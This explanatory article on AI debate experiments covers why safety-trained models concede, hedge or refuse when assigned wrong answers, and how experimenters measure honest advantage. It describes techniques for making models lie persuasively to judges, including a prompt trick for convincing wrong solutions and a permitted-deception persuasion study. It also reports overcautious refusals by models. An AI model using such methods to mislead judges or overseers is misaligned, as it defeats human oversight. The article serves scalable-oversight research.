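# Weak dishonest play by safety-trained language models in debate experiments

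## How debate experiments work and why one side must argue for a wrong answer

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check themselves. Two systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them (a person or a weaker model) picks the answer that seems right. Most tests of debate with language models require one of the two models to defend a wrong answer. Models that developers have trained to be honest often do this badly, hedging or admitting that the opponent is right. The judge then finds the right answer easily, which makes it hard to tell how much the debate helped.

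Debate is one answer to what researchers call the scalable oversight problem. Developers shape language models largely through human judgement. People compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. When they cannot, training rewards a model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) adds that people judge partly by prior belief and bias, which an advanced system may learn to exploit.

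### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the judge a second expert who benefits from exposing the first. In their zero-sum game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

In one example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because each agent has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out. An agent that changes its answer partway through the debate, for example to Hawaii, loses.

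"AI Safety via Debate" rests on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, the hope is that neither agent can do better than to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, so training two copies of a model against each other would push both towards honesty. The paper says that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. On its own, H can settle only easy questions. If one agent can give H a proof x to check, H can settle any question whose answer has a checkable proof. If a second agent can respond with an objection y, the test becomes whether there is an x that H accepts against every possible y. Each further round adds another such layer, and with enough rounds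 a fast judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any board game of limited length.

A debate can narrow a large claim to one small enough for the judge to test. For example, suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes below some enormous number, and she must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this on the half he chose, and after a manageable number of steps they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

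The theorem assumes optimal play. A true claim that survives an opponent who searched for the best objection has passed a much stronger test than one whose opponent did not try. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where an amateur can watch one game between two professionals and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player, but that inference fails if one of them was not trying to win.

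### One debate, from question to verdict

The agents in the 2018 proposal choose their own answers. Most experimenters assign the answers instead, and the main reason is scoring. To learn whether judges pick the truth, the experimenter has to know which answer is true and has to make sure that somebody argues for the other one. Two copies of a capable model, left to themselves, would presumably often choose the same answer and leave the judge nothing to decide. (Some experimenters do let debaters choose, among them Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.)

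*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this type and includes several transcripts. In one, the question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is a friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they prospect, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch, while in the wrong one, Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the way.

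Two copies of the model debate, and the one assigned the correct answer is called the honest debater while the other, assigned the wrong answer, is called the dishonest debater. These labels refer only to the assignment. The nearly identical prompts tell each debater which answer to defend and instruct it to persuade a judge who cannot see the story, but they don't say whether the answer is right. Both debaters have the full story, so they could work this out.

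The debaters argue for three rounds. In each round, they reason in private scratchpads and then write simultaneously, aiming for about 100 words each. The honest debater opens with a line in which the two children have "hiked and searched most of the forenoon". The dishonest debater opens with a genuine quotation in which Eddie explains isotopes at length. In the second round, the honest debater points out that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, after the hike, when Teena's mother asks. The dishonest debater answers that the hike "doubles as an educational journey" and adds another genuine quotation. In the last round, the honest debater repeats the order of events, and the dishonest debater argues that the timing doesn't matter because Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge concludes that the talk about isotopes took place at dinner and assigns 85% probability to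 the correct answer.

The dishonest debater lost, but it conceded nothing and switched to a new argument whenever the old one failed. It came close to being the *committed* dishonest debater that a test of debate requires, one that argues as hard for a wrong answer as it would for a right one.

### The hidden story

The question about Teena comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset based on texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Freelance writers wrote its 6,737 questions, each with four options, and earned a bonus for hard ones. A question counted as hard if most people got it wrong with 45 seconds' access to the text but readers with unlimited time got it right. About half of the questions meet that standard.

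The untimed readers also marked which wrong option was the best "distractor". Debate experimenters usually pair this option with the correct answer, so the dishonest debater has to argue for it. The readers agreed only weakly on the best distractor. Their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 on the correct answer, so some dishonest debaters probably get a much better case to argue than others.

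Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used hard questions about old science-fiction stories and hid the story from the judge. This information asymmetry stands in for the gap in ability that may one day separate people from the systems they supervise. Khan and colleagues chose it after GPT-4 debaters failed to improve a weaker judge's answers when nothing was hidden. Because the stories are invented and obscure, the judge has little to go on. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%. However, hiding the story only makes the debaters better informed than the judge, not more intelligent. Carro and colleagues hid nothing and relied on a gap in ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and lay people or weaker models as judges.

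If the judge had no access to the story, a dishonest debater could make up a different one, so the experimenters let debaters quote from the text. In Khan and colleagues' version, a program compares each quotation with the text, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and marks it as verified or unverified. Judges are instructed to trust only verified quotations.

A match proves that the words occur in the story, but not who spoke them or when, so a debater that is willing to lie can still mislead the judge. In another of the printed debates, about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier, the dishonest debater insisted that Paul spoke a line that is actually the narrator's. The quotation was accurate, the honest debater didn't quote enough of the surrounding dialogue to settle who spoke it, and the judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

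### What consultancy controls for

A debate might help a judge by providing information from informed sources, even if those sources never challenged each other. Comparing debate with a judge who gets no help would not separate this benefit from the benefit of having opponents. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert and then picks an answer. The experimenter assigns this consultant the correct answer to defend half of the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. The researchers also doubled the consultant's length limits, so that the judge gets the same allowance of argument and quotation per round as in a debate. Any difference in results between debate and consultancy is then mostly the effect of having an opponent.

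They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which one person rates one expert and nobody contradicts the expert. They acknowledge that a real model would be right more than half of the time, but their consultant argues for the right answer only half of the time, to match debate. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not give by itself can make the baseline artificially weak. In any case, consultancy, like debate, needs a model that can argue well for a wrong answer.

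### Accuracy, win rate and Elo

*Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. In debate, experimenters usually measure it in self-play, where two copies of the same model debate each other. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues run each question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, and average the two accuracies.

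A debater's *win rate* is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have the two debaters swap answers, run the debates again and average the results. A debater that wins 70% of the time with one set of answers and 50% with the other has an averaged win rate of 60%. Researchers can calculate this average without knowing which answers are true.

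Comparing many debaters calls for a common scale, and for this Khan and colleagues borrow the Elo rating from chess. Each debater gets a number E, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often the first debater beats the second:

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

If a debater leads its opponent by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so the debater should win about 64% of its debates. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and equal ratings give 50%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the experimenters fix one debater at zero and choose the other ratings to make the predicted win rates match the observed ones as closely as possible.

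When the true answers are known, researchers can give each debater two ratings, one for arguing for the correct answer and one for arguing for the wrong answer. The first rating minus the second is the debater's *honest advantage*. Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall.

In self-play, the honest copy wins exactly when the judge is right, so the formula converts the honest advantage, which is the gap between the model's two ratings, into a predicted judge accuracy. If a model rates 100 when honest and 0 when dishonest, its advantage is 100 points and judges should be right about 64% of the time. If the honest rating rises to 200, the prediction becomes 76%. The prediction is also 76% if the honest rating stays at 100 and the dishonest rating falls to −100. Judge accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish stronger honest play from weaker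 dishonest play, although the two mean very different things for debate as a method of oversight.

### What safety training rewards

Safety training is fine-tuning that makes a model helpful, honest and harmless. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. For most of the work in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) did not define "helpful" or "harmless" and let their crowdworkers interpret the words themselves. The method therefore rewards what raters approve of. Khan and colleagues reason that answers that look good to people are often correct, and that RLHF promotes honesty to that extent.

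Raters can also reward caution. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, reports that crowdworkers had favoured evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant trained on their ratings often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful or dishonest requests. Bai and colleagues trained such models alongside helpful and harmless ones and found the helpful-only models far easier to provoke into harmful output. That is a defect for most purposes, but it might be useful in a debate, because the most helpful response to an instruction to defend answer B is a strong case for B, whether or not B is correct.

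So the experiment needs a capable liar, but most of the models available to experimenters have been trained not to lie. Michael and colleagues recruited competitive debaters from New York University, and judges believed 40% of the dishonest human consultants but only 13% of the dishonest GPT-4 ones. They suspected that RLHF was part of the reason. Three years later, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fits its assigned side, because models "fine-tuned to be truthful" might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

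## What weak dishonest play looks like and why it happens

A debater assigned to defend a wrong answer can fail to make a strong case in several ways, some much more obvious than others. It can refuse the task, or accept it and then concede. It can build an argument but hint that part of it is false. It can hedge until there is hardly a claim left to judge, or argue with little effort.

The examples below are invented. In each one, the question is what the interior angles of a hexagon add up to. The correct answer is 720 degrees, but the debater has to defend 540, the total for a pentagon.

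| Form | Constructed example |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal | "I can't argue for 540 degrees, because that would mislead the judge." |
| Concession | "My assigned answer is 540, but the angles of a hexagon add up to 720. My opponent is right." |
| Hint at an error | "Diagonals from one corner cut the hexagon into triangles. If we count three of them and set aside the fourth, we get 3 × 180 = 540." |
| Hedging | "There may be ways of measuring on which 540 is defensible, though 720 also has a good deal of support." |
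| Low effort | "The answer is 540. This is a well-known result, and my opponent has not disproved it." |
| None (a committed dishonest debater) | "Draw every diagonal from one corner. There are three, and each marks off a triangle worth 180 degrees, which makes 540. My opponent has counted one triangle too many." |

The argument in the last row is also false, because three diagonals from one corner leave four triangles. But a judge who doesn't remember much geometry might accept it, so the honest debater has to find the mistake. The honest debater has little to do against the other five.

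### What experimenters have seen

Khan and colleagues mention refusal only in passing. In one of their procedures, a critic model comments on a draft argument and the debater then revises it. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its draft, and the experimenters kept the original. Since the model had already written that draft, the request to argue cannot fully explain its refusals.

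Concession was more common. Khan and colleagues describe a "self-defeating bias" in debaters and consultants, which "often concede" when they argue for the incorrect answer. Some debaters also hinted that their answer was wrong. To defend a wrong answer to a mathematical question, a debater has to plant a mistake in its working, and some then acknowledged the mistake. Dishonest debaters were more likely than honest ones to mention in their argument that they had received a critique, so the judge could tell that somebody had already found fault with it. The experimenters eventually discarded any response that contained the word "critique".

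Hedging and low effort are harder to document, because honest debaters argue badly too. Khan and colleagues read all the debates in which a human judge picked the wrong answer and found that the honest debater chose its quotations poorly in 67% of them and failed to answer its opponent properly in 26%. To tell whether a model is reluctant to defend a wrong answer, one therefore has to compare its case with the one it makes for the other side of the same question.

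Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 candidate arguments on each turn. To choose among them, they used a copy of the model that could not see the story to rate how persuasive each one was. By this rough measure, the dishonest debater's arguments varied much more in persuasiveness than the honest debater's. The dishonest debater's ratings also fell from round to round, while the honest debater's rose. The same model could evidently write both a persuasive case and a feeble one for the wrong answer on the same turn.

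### More in algebra than in fiction

How often debaters reveal that they are defending a wrong answer depends heavily on the questions. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly because self-defeating behaviour is rare there, especially when the dishonest debater gets the best distractor. They found it a problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects, and on AQuA, which consists of algebra word problems. In their recommendations they give no figures for these frequencies, but they do report that concessions affected an extra 3% of all questions after they reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt.

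A small project for an AI safety course in spring 2024 found the same thing on MMLU's abstract algebra questions, using slightly modified versions of the same prompts. With GPT-4 as the debater, self-defeating behaviour was the default, and it persisted when the instructions told the model not to deviate from its assigned answer. The write-up gives no counts, so this is an informal observation, but it agrees with what Khan's group saw on MMLU as a whole. GPT-4 could always pick the correct option when it acted as the judge on these questions, so it was in a good position to know that the answer it had to defend was wrong.

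Debaters also did badly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but for a different reason. Khan and colleagues report that in informal trials the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive argument. An observer who looked only at how weak the arguments were could have mistaken this lack of knowledge for the earlier problem.

### Unwilling or unable

Khan and colleagues give two reasons for self-defeating behaviour. RLHF promotes honesty, so a model trained that way may be *unwilling* to argue for a falsehood, meaning that it could produce a strong argument but training has made it unlikely to. Alternatively, it may be *unable* to argue well for a falsehood. For example, it is very hard to write a convincing proof of a wrong algebra answer. The difference matters a great deal for debate because weak arguments for the wrong answer help the judge. If no debater could make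 a good case for that answer, the judge can expect the same help from debaters that are trying to deceive. If the debater was merely unwilling, that help may disappear with a model that is willing to argue for falsehoods.

If debaters play weakly because they are unwilling to argue for answers they believe are false, this should depend on their training, so a helpful-only model should concede less than a safety-trained one on the same question. Permission to deceive, or a change of wording, should also affect how well they argue. A debater should falter when assigned an answer it believes is false, even if that answer is correct, and should fully defend a wrong answer it believes. The choice of dataset should matter little, provided the model can tell which answer is wrong.

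If the models are instead unable to argue the dishonest side well, weak play should depend on the question. Every model should struggle with the same items, whether or not it has had safety training, and so should human debaters. Permission to deceive would not help, since it supplies no arguments. A more capable model might find a better case, but only where one exists.

The way the models fail is also a clue to the cause. A debater that wants to win but has no good case will bluff. People assigned the hopeless side in a debating competition do not usually tell the judges that their opponents are right. Inability alone should therefore produce bad arguments, so open concessions need some further explanation.

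The gap between fiction and algebra looks like evidence of inability, because a QuALITY story contains plenty of material to quote in support of a wrong answer and an algebra problem offers nothing comparable. But the debater may also not notice that its answer is wrong on QuALITY, in which case its training would give it no reason to resist arguing for it. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, since a model judge with access to the story picked the correct answer 92.5% of the time. Still, a debater that could answer the question correctly may not work out the answer while arguing for another one.

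A model that writes out an algebra solution has to work through the steps and may reach the correct result along the way, whereas a debater collecting quotations can more easily skip a passage that hurts its case. Models can also end up arguing for the correct answer when nobody has assigned them a side. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model, which sometimes argued for the correct answer even though its own guess was wrong. A reluctance to deceive does not explain such cases.

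Debates in which a critic commented on drafts provide better evidence that inability plays a part. Khan and colleagues saw more concessions in these debates, which they attribute to feedback that the dishonest debater found hard or impossible to act on. For example, a debater asked for a supporting quotation that the story did not contain might give up an answer it had been defending adequately.

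Other observations suggest unwillingness. Minor edits to prompts in the revision procedure sometimes changed the share of questions with concessions by 2% or 3%, although the questions and available evidence stayed the same. Some prompt changes that worked for Claude models did not work for GPT models. Khan and colleagues also warn against telling a debater that its answer is incorrect, because current RLHF-trained models are then more likely to defeat themselves, even though they still have the same arguments.

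GPT-4 can also write a wrong algebra solution without giving itself away. The course project almost eliminated self-defeating behaviour with a prompt that had the model first imagine a student's mistake, though it is unclear whether those solutions would survive an attentive opponent. Khan and colleagues found signs of unused ability on QuALITY as well. When they sampled more arguments from a consultant and kept the most persuasive, consultants with the wrong answer gained more than those with the right one. They suggest that RLHF had left the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so selection could improve the incorrect arguments more. In debate, however, the honest side gained more than the dishonest side.

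The two causes probably work together. Khan and colleagues describe a debater that concedes if it cannot find a convincing argument. This suggests that the debater argues as long as its best case meets some threshold, which safety training raises. The best distractors in QuALITY usually allow a case that is good enough, while wrong algebra answers seldom do. This would explain why both the dataset and the wording matter, and why a debater without a good case confesses when it could bluff. It also implies that a helpful-only model would concede less on algebra but still lose many of the debates. Khan and colleagues did expect helpful-only models to do better on MMLU and AQuA. To check the threshold explanation, an experimenter would have to count concessions and losses separately.

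### Arguing against belief

If debaters are unwilling to say what they believe is false, their beliefs should matter even on questions with no correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a year before their study with lay judges. They point out that a lie is ordinarily something the speaker believes is false, whereas debate experiments treat any defence of a wrong answer as a lie. So they used subjective questions and measured the debaters' opinions beforehand.

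The researchers began with 300 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction, and 50 were contentious matters of opinion. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered each question five times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer as its belief. They then rephrased the questions and dropped those on which any model gave inconsistent answers, which left 145.

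They also measured how much each model's answers varied when they repeated a question. They used entropy, the sum of −p log p over three types of answer (either of the two stances, or a refusal to take one), where p is the share of answers of each type. The entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same type of answer and about 1.10 if it spreads its answers evenly over all three. The four averages lay between 0.011 and 0.021, so the models were very consistent, although the researchers call their method of measuring beliefs relatively weak.

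In the main experiment, every pair of models debated each question twice, swapping stances the second time. The debaters wrote simultaneously, for three rounds of about 200 words each. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged each debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time. This gave 12 debates and 24 verdicts per question. Overall, o3 was the most persuasive, with an Elo rating of about 111, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 13, GPT-4o at −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.

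The researchers then gave each model two ratings, one for debates in which it argued for its belief and one for those in which it argued against it. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for what they believed. The same pattern appeared in consultancy and in sequential debates, where one debater sees the other's argument before replying. Carro and colleagues conclude that the result supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

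But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions, which would explain the ratings equally well. Haiku's verdicts hardly depended on who was arguing. On an average question, it chose the same stance in 84.5% of the simultaneous debates, compared with about 58% expected from a judge that tossed a coin for each of 24 verdicts. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

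A rough calculation suggests that Haiku's own opinions could give debaters an Elo lead when they argue for their beliefs, even if they don't lie badly. Suppose Haiku and the debaters agree on every question, and Haiku follows its own opinion in 84.5% of debates, however well either side argues. A debater arguing for its belief then wins 84.5% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 295 points. If Haiku and the debaters agree on only three-quarters of the questions, the lead is still about 125 points.

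Haiku probably agreed with the other models on most of the questions. The researchers kept only questions on which all four models held settled views, and some of these are fairly one-sided, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he does not have. When the choice was between breaking the law and breaking a promise, the models always chose to break the promise.

The judge's consistency doesn't show which explanation is right, though. If all the debaters hold the same opinion, the same stance always has the sincere advocate, so a judge that responded only to sincere arguments would also pick the same side every time. To separate the explanations, one could ask Haiku for its opinion without any debate, or look at questions on which the debaters disagree, where the same stance has a sincere advocate in one debate and an insincere one in another. Carro and colleagues leave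 measuring judges' beliefs to future work.

Differences between the models don't help much in identifying the cause either. If the judge's opinion were the only cause and every debater shared it, arguing against its belief should hurt each model's performance about equally. In sequential debates, it hurt o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash relatively little and GPT-4o a lot. But in simultaneous debates, Gemini was one of the two models whose performance dropped most.

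In the opening prompts they published, Carro and colleagues also told the debaters to convince a judge whose character they had designed to conflict with a model's beliefs. In one example, the judge is a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. The actual judge had no such character and had instructions to be objective. A debater that argued against its belief may therefore have tailored its case to the judge described in the prompt instead of the actual one.

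Before the sequential debates and the consultancies, the researchers let a model choose which stance to defend. With no description of the judge, the models rarely departed from their earlier opinion, but when the description of an invented judge suggested disagreement with them, they often switched to the judge's side. If the models had a strong aversion to defending what they did not believe, they would not have switched so easily, at least on questions of this type.

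A second test also makes it doubtful that the models put less effort into insincere arguments. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments written by the same model on one question, one for the model's belief and one against it, and was not told which was which. For all four models, it rated the arguments against belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and to attack the opponent more. If GPT-5-chat shares the common opinions, a bias towards its own views cannot explain the result, because it gave higher ratings to arguments against those views.

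Carro and colleagues note that lying takes people effort and often produces longer and more elaborate accounts, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems. An unpopular stance may also need more argument than one that seems obvious. Either way, clarity and relevance are not the same as persuasiveness, and GPT-5-chat saw isolated arguments instead of whole debates. The Elo ratings are weak evidence that these models lie badly, and GPT-5-chat's preferences are some evidence against low effort. Neither result is evidence about refusal or concession, because the prompts prohibited the debaters from conceding or abandoning their stance.

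### Newer models

Most direct observations of concession concern models from 2023 and early 2024, and concession rates for debaters from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Carro and colleagues forbade concessions and report no rate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how debate performs as the models' general ability changes. It assumes that both debaters will "faithfully engage" and lists this assumption as a limitation.

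The closest evidence comes from persuasion experiments that measured how often a model convinced people of false answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant had no opponent, so the set-up resembles consultancy more than debate. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong. In a preliminary test, students answered only 47% correctly.

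The assistant in the first two experiments was GPT-4.5. Its prompt explicitly allowed it to give false information and explained that participants had consented to temporary deception and would learn the truth afterwards. With this permission, the model could lie very effectively. At the end of the first experiment, it argued against each participant's original answer to a question they had been unsure about. It persuaded them in 82% of cases when its own answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, the assistant had to talk participants out of correct answers in which they had 95% confidence on average. It succeeded with 42% of those who talked with it, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint.

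False answers were less persuasive when people had more to check them against. The first conversation in each session was about a question the participant felt confident on. In those conversations, across the first two experiments combined, the assistant persuaded 84% of the participants who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood.

Even with permission to deceive, however, a model may not be able to argue well for every false answer. Jones and colleagues observe that advisors had trouble maintaining some incorrect positions coherently, which is consistent with inability being part of the cause.

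## The view that truth has an advantage of its own

A debater defending a wrong answer may lose because it is reluctant to lie, or because the facts help its opponent. The case for debate depends on the second reason. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Irving and colleagues hoped, judges should keep finding the right answer even when dishonest debaters do their best. Khan and colleagues provide the main evidence for this from language models. They made debaters more persuasive and measured how judges' accuracy changed.

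### Debate against consultancy

In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played every debater and every consultant, using the hidden QuALITY stories. Each session had three rounds. Consultants could write up to 300 words per round and debaters up to 150 each, so a judge never read more than 900 words. On every turn a program submitted the most persuasive of the model's 16 drafts. Khan and colleagues report these accuracies:

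| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge with access to the story scored 92.5%. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between that judge and a judge with no help, while consultancy closed about 13%.

The human figures come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The researchers chose them from 30 people because they tended to agree with the others and explained their choices well, not because they got hard questions right. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two figures. In some sessions the judge could also question the debaters between rounds. This did not change accuracy in debate. Debate beat consultancy whether or not judges could ask questions, but the difference was only just significant when they could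 (p = 0.048, against 0.001 when they could not).

The model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy also shows how well GPT-4-Turbo could lie. Since half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. The difference would probably have been much larger if the incorrect consultants had often confessed. Yet when the same model argued for the same kind of wrong answer against an opponent, the judge was right 76% of the time. That improvement is hard to attribute to weak lying. The argument is weaker for human judges, whose 78% accuracy in consultancy implies a difference of 56 points.

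Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds, and model judges reached their best accuracy after only one or two. Both sides write simultaneously in the first round, so the dishonest debater has not yet read its opponent's arguments. This weakens one possible reply, that a safety-trained model may become more reluctant when it has an opponent, because it has to read the contradicting passages that a lone consultant can ignore.

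That finding is also a problem for the view that debate works mainly because honest debaters refute lies. On that view, accuracy should rise once honest debaters can reply, but it did not. Khan and colleagues infer that dishonest debaters become more persuasive to model judges as the rounds go on.

Truth may have an advantage in these debates mostly because the stories contain better passages for the right answer. When Khan and colleagues let debaters quote but not argue, model judges were much more accurate than in ordinary debates. Judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote. A debater restricted to quotations cannot hedge or concede, although it could still choose its passages badly, so the high accuracy in the quotation-only debates suggests that the advantage comes from the stories.

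### How best-of-N works

The claim that truth gains from more persuasive debaters depends on how the experimenters made them more persuasive, which was mainly through best-of-N sampling. With N set to 16, each turn of a debate goes as follows.

1. The debater writes 48 drafts, three for every one needed. A program fills 16 places with drafts of 70 to 150 words, and shortens others if too few qualify.
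2. The program removes the debater's private reasoning and marks each quotation as verified or unverified.
3. It adds each draft separately to the transcript of the debate so far. The opponent is writing at the same time and has no reply ready, so the program inserts a dummy one: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot see the story, reads each version and chooses between answers A and B. The draft's score is the logarithm of the probability that this copy gives to the debater's answer.
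5. The program submits the draft with the highest score and discards the rest.

Khan and colleagues print two scored drafts from a debate about whether a narrator sees a swindler called Gorb as a hero. One scored −0.00015 and the other −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both drafts would probably persuade a judge, but the program selects the first.

Choosing from several drafts helps a model win debates, up to a point. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Claude 2.1 won 60% of its debates against an unaided copy of itself when it could choose from four drafts. GPT-4-Turbo's own debating improved with up to 16 drafts but was no better with 32.

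### What selection did to the honest advantage

If the honest debater's advantage came only from the dishonest debater's reluctance, the dishonest debater would write a committed argument on some turns and hedge or concede on others. Selecting the better drafts would remove those that hedge or concede, so it should help the dishonest side more and shrink the advantage.

This is also expected on statistical grounds. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 drafts scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so selection helps most when a side's drafts vary most in quality, as the dishonest side's did in these debates.

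Khan and colleagues tested 20 debaters in a tournament, using four language models with different amounts of sampling and revision. Each debater played four matches on 291 questions. The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when arguing honestly. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The pattern also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

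In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as N rose, because incorrect consultants gained more than correct ones. Khan and colleagues attribute this to RLHF, which had left the dishonest side more room to improve.

The two trends make a better argument together than either does alone. Selection found more persuasive lies in consultancy, so a lack of good lies among the model's drafts probably doesn't explain why accuracy rose with selection in debate. Those lies apparently failed when an opponent argued for the truth.

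The most obvious of several objections to this conclusion is that best-of-N can choose only among arguments the model produces. Suppose the model argues as well as it can in one out of ten drafts for the wrong answer. The chance that 16 independent drafts include at least one of these is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. If the rate is one in a hundred, the chance falls to 15%, and the debater needs such a draft in every round. Selection can therefore compensate for mild reluctance to argue for the wrong answer but not for strong reluctance. It also cannot produce a strategy the model never tries, such as a deception planned over all three rounds.

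The honest advantage could also rise because models are reluctant to argue dishonestly. A debater's overall rating depends on how well it argues both sides. If safety training limits how well models argue the dishonest side, the debaters with high overall ratings will be those that argue the honest side best. For example, if two models both rate 0 when dishonest, and 100 and 200 when honest, the second is more persuasive overall and has the larger honest advantage, even though it is no better at arguing dishonestly. In the consultancy results, incorrect consultants did improve, which counts against a complete limit but doesn't rule out a partial one.

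The tournament also varied both the model and the amount of selection, and Khan and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered most for persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo differs from GPT-3.5-Turbo in many ways that could help an honest debater, such as quoting more accurately. Comparing different values of N within a single model avoids these differences. Judges still became more accurate as N increased, but the link was weaker when a different model, GPT-4-Base, scored the drafts.

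The dummy reply also makes selection favour arguments that sound convincing when the opponent answers with an empty assertion. Those may be the lies that a real opponent can expose most easily, such as a bold claim that one quotation disproves. A scoring model that accounted for the opponent's best reply might pick a more cautious lie and help the dishonest side much more.

The trend is also less clear with human judges. Over several experiments with GPT-4 models, human accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%, even though the first experiment used no selection. Each experiment used different questions, so small effects would be hard to detect. People were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16. That fits the trend, but the difference comes from a change of model.

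The results show that persuasion and truth can rise together under moderate pressure. Khan and colleagues call this weak evidence about optimal play, and note that because their models tend towards honesty, it is unclear how debate would fare with deceptive ones. The results also do not show whether the pattern holds for debaters trained to win.

### People who lie on instruction

Using human debaters avoids the problem of safety training, because people will argue for a wrong answer when the rules of a game require it. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debating team, and six belonged to the research team.

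The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, then took turns. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate.

A debater's score was log2(p), where p was the final probability the judge gave to its answer, so a probability of 50% scored −1. A debater who conceded and left the judge at 5% would score −4.3, while one who raised that to 20% would score −2.3. Debaters therefore had a reason to keep arguing even when they were likely to lose. Dishonest debaters also had their own leaderboard, where they competed only with others who had argued for wrong answers.

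Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They believed 40% of the dishonest consultants, so the people who lied could be convincing. But the dishonest side won only 16% of debates, where it faced an informed opponent. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

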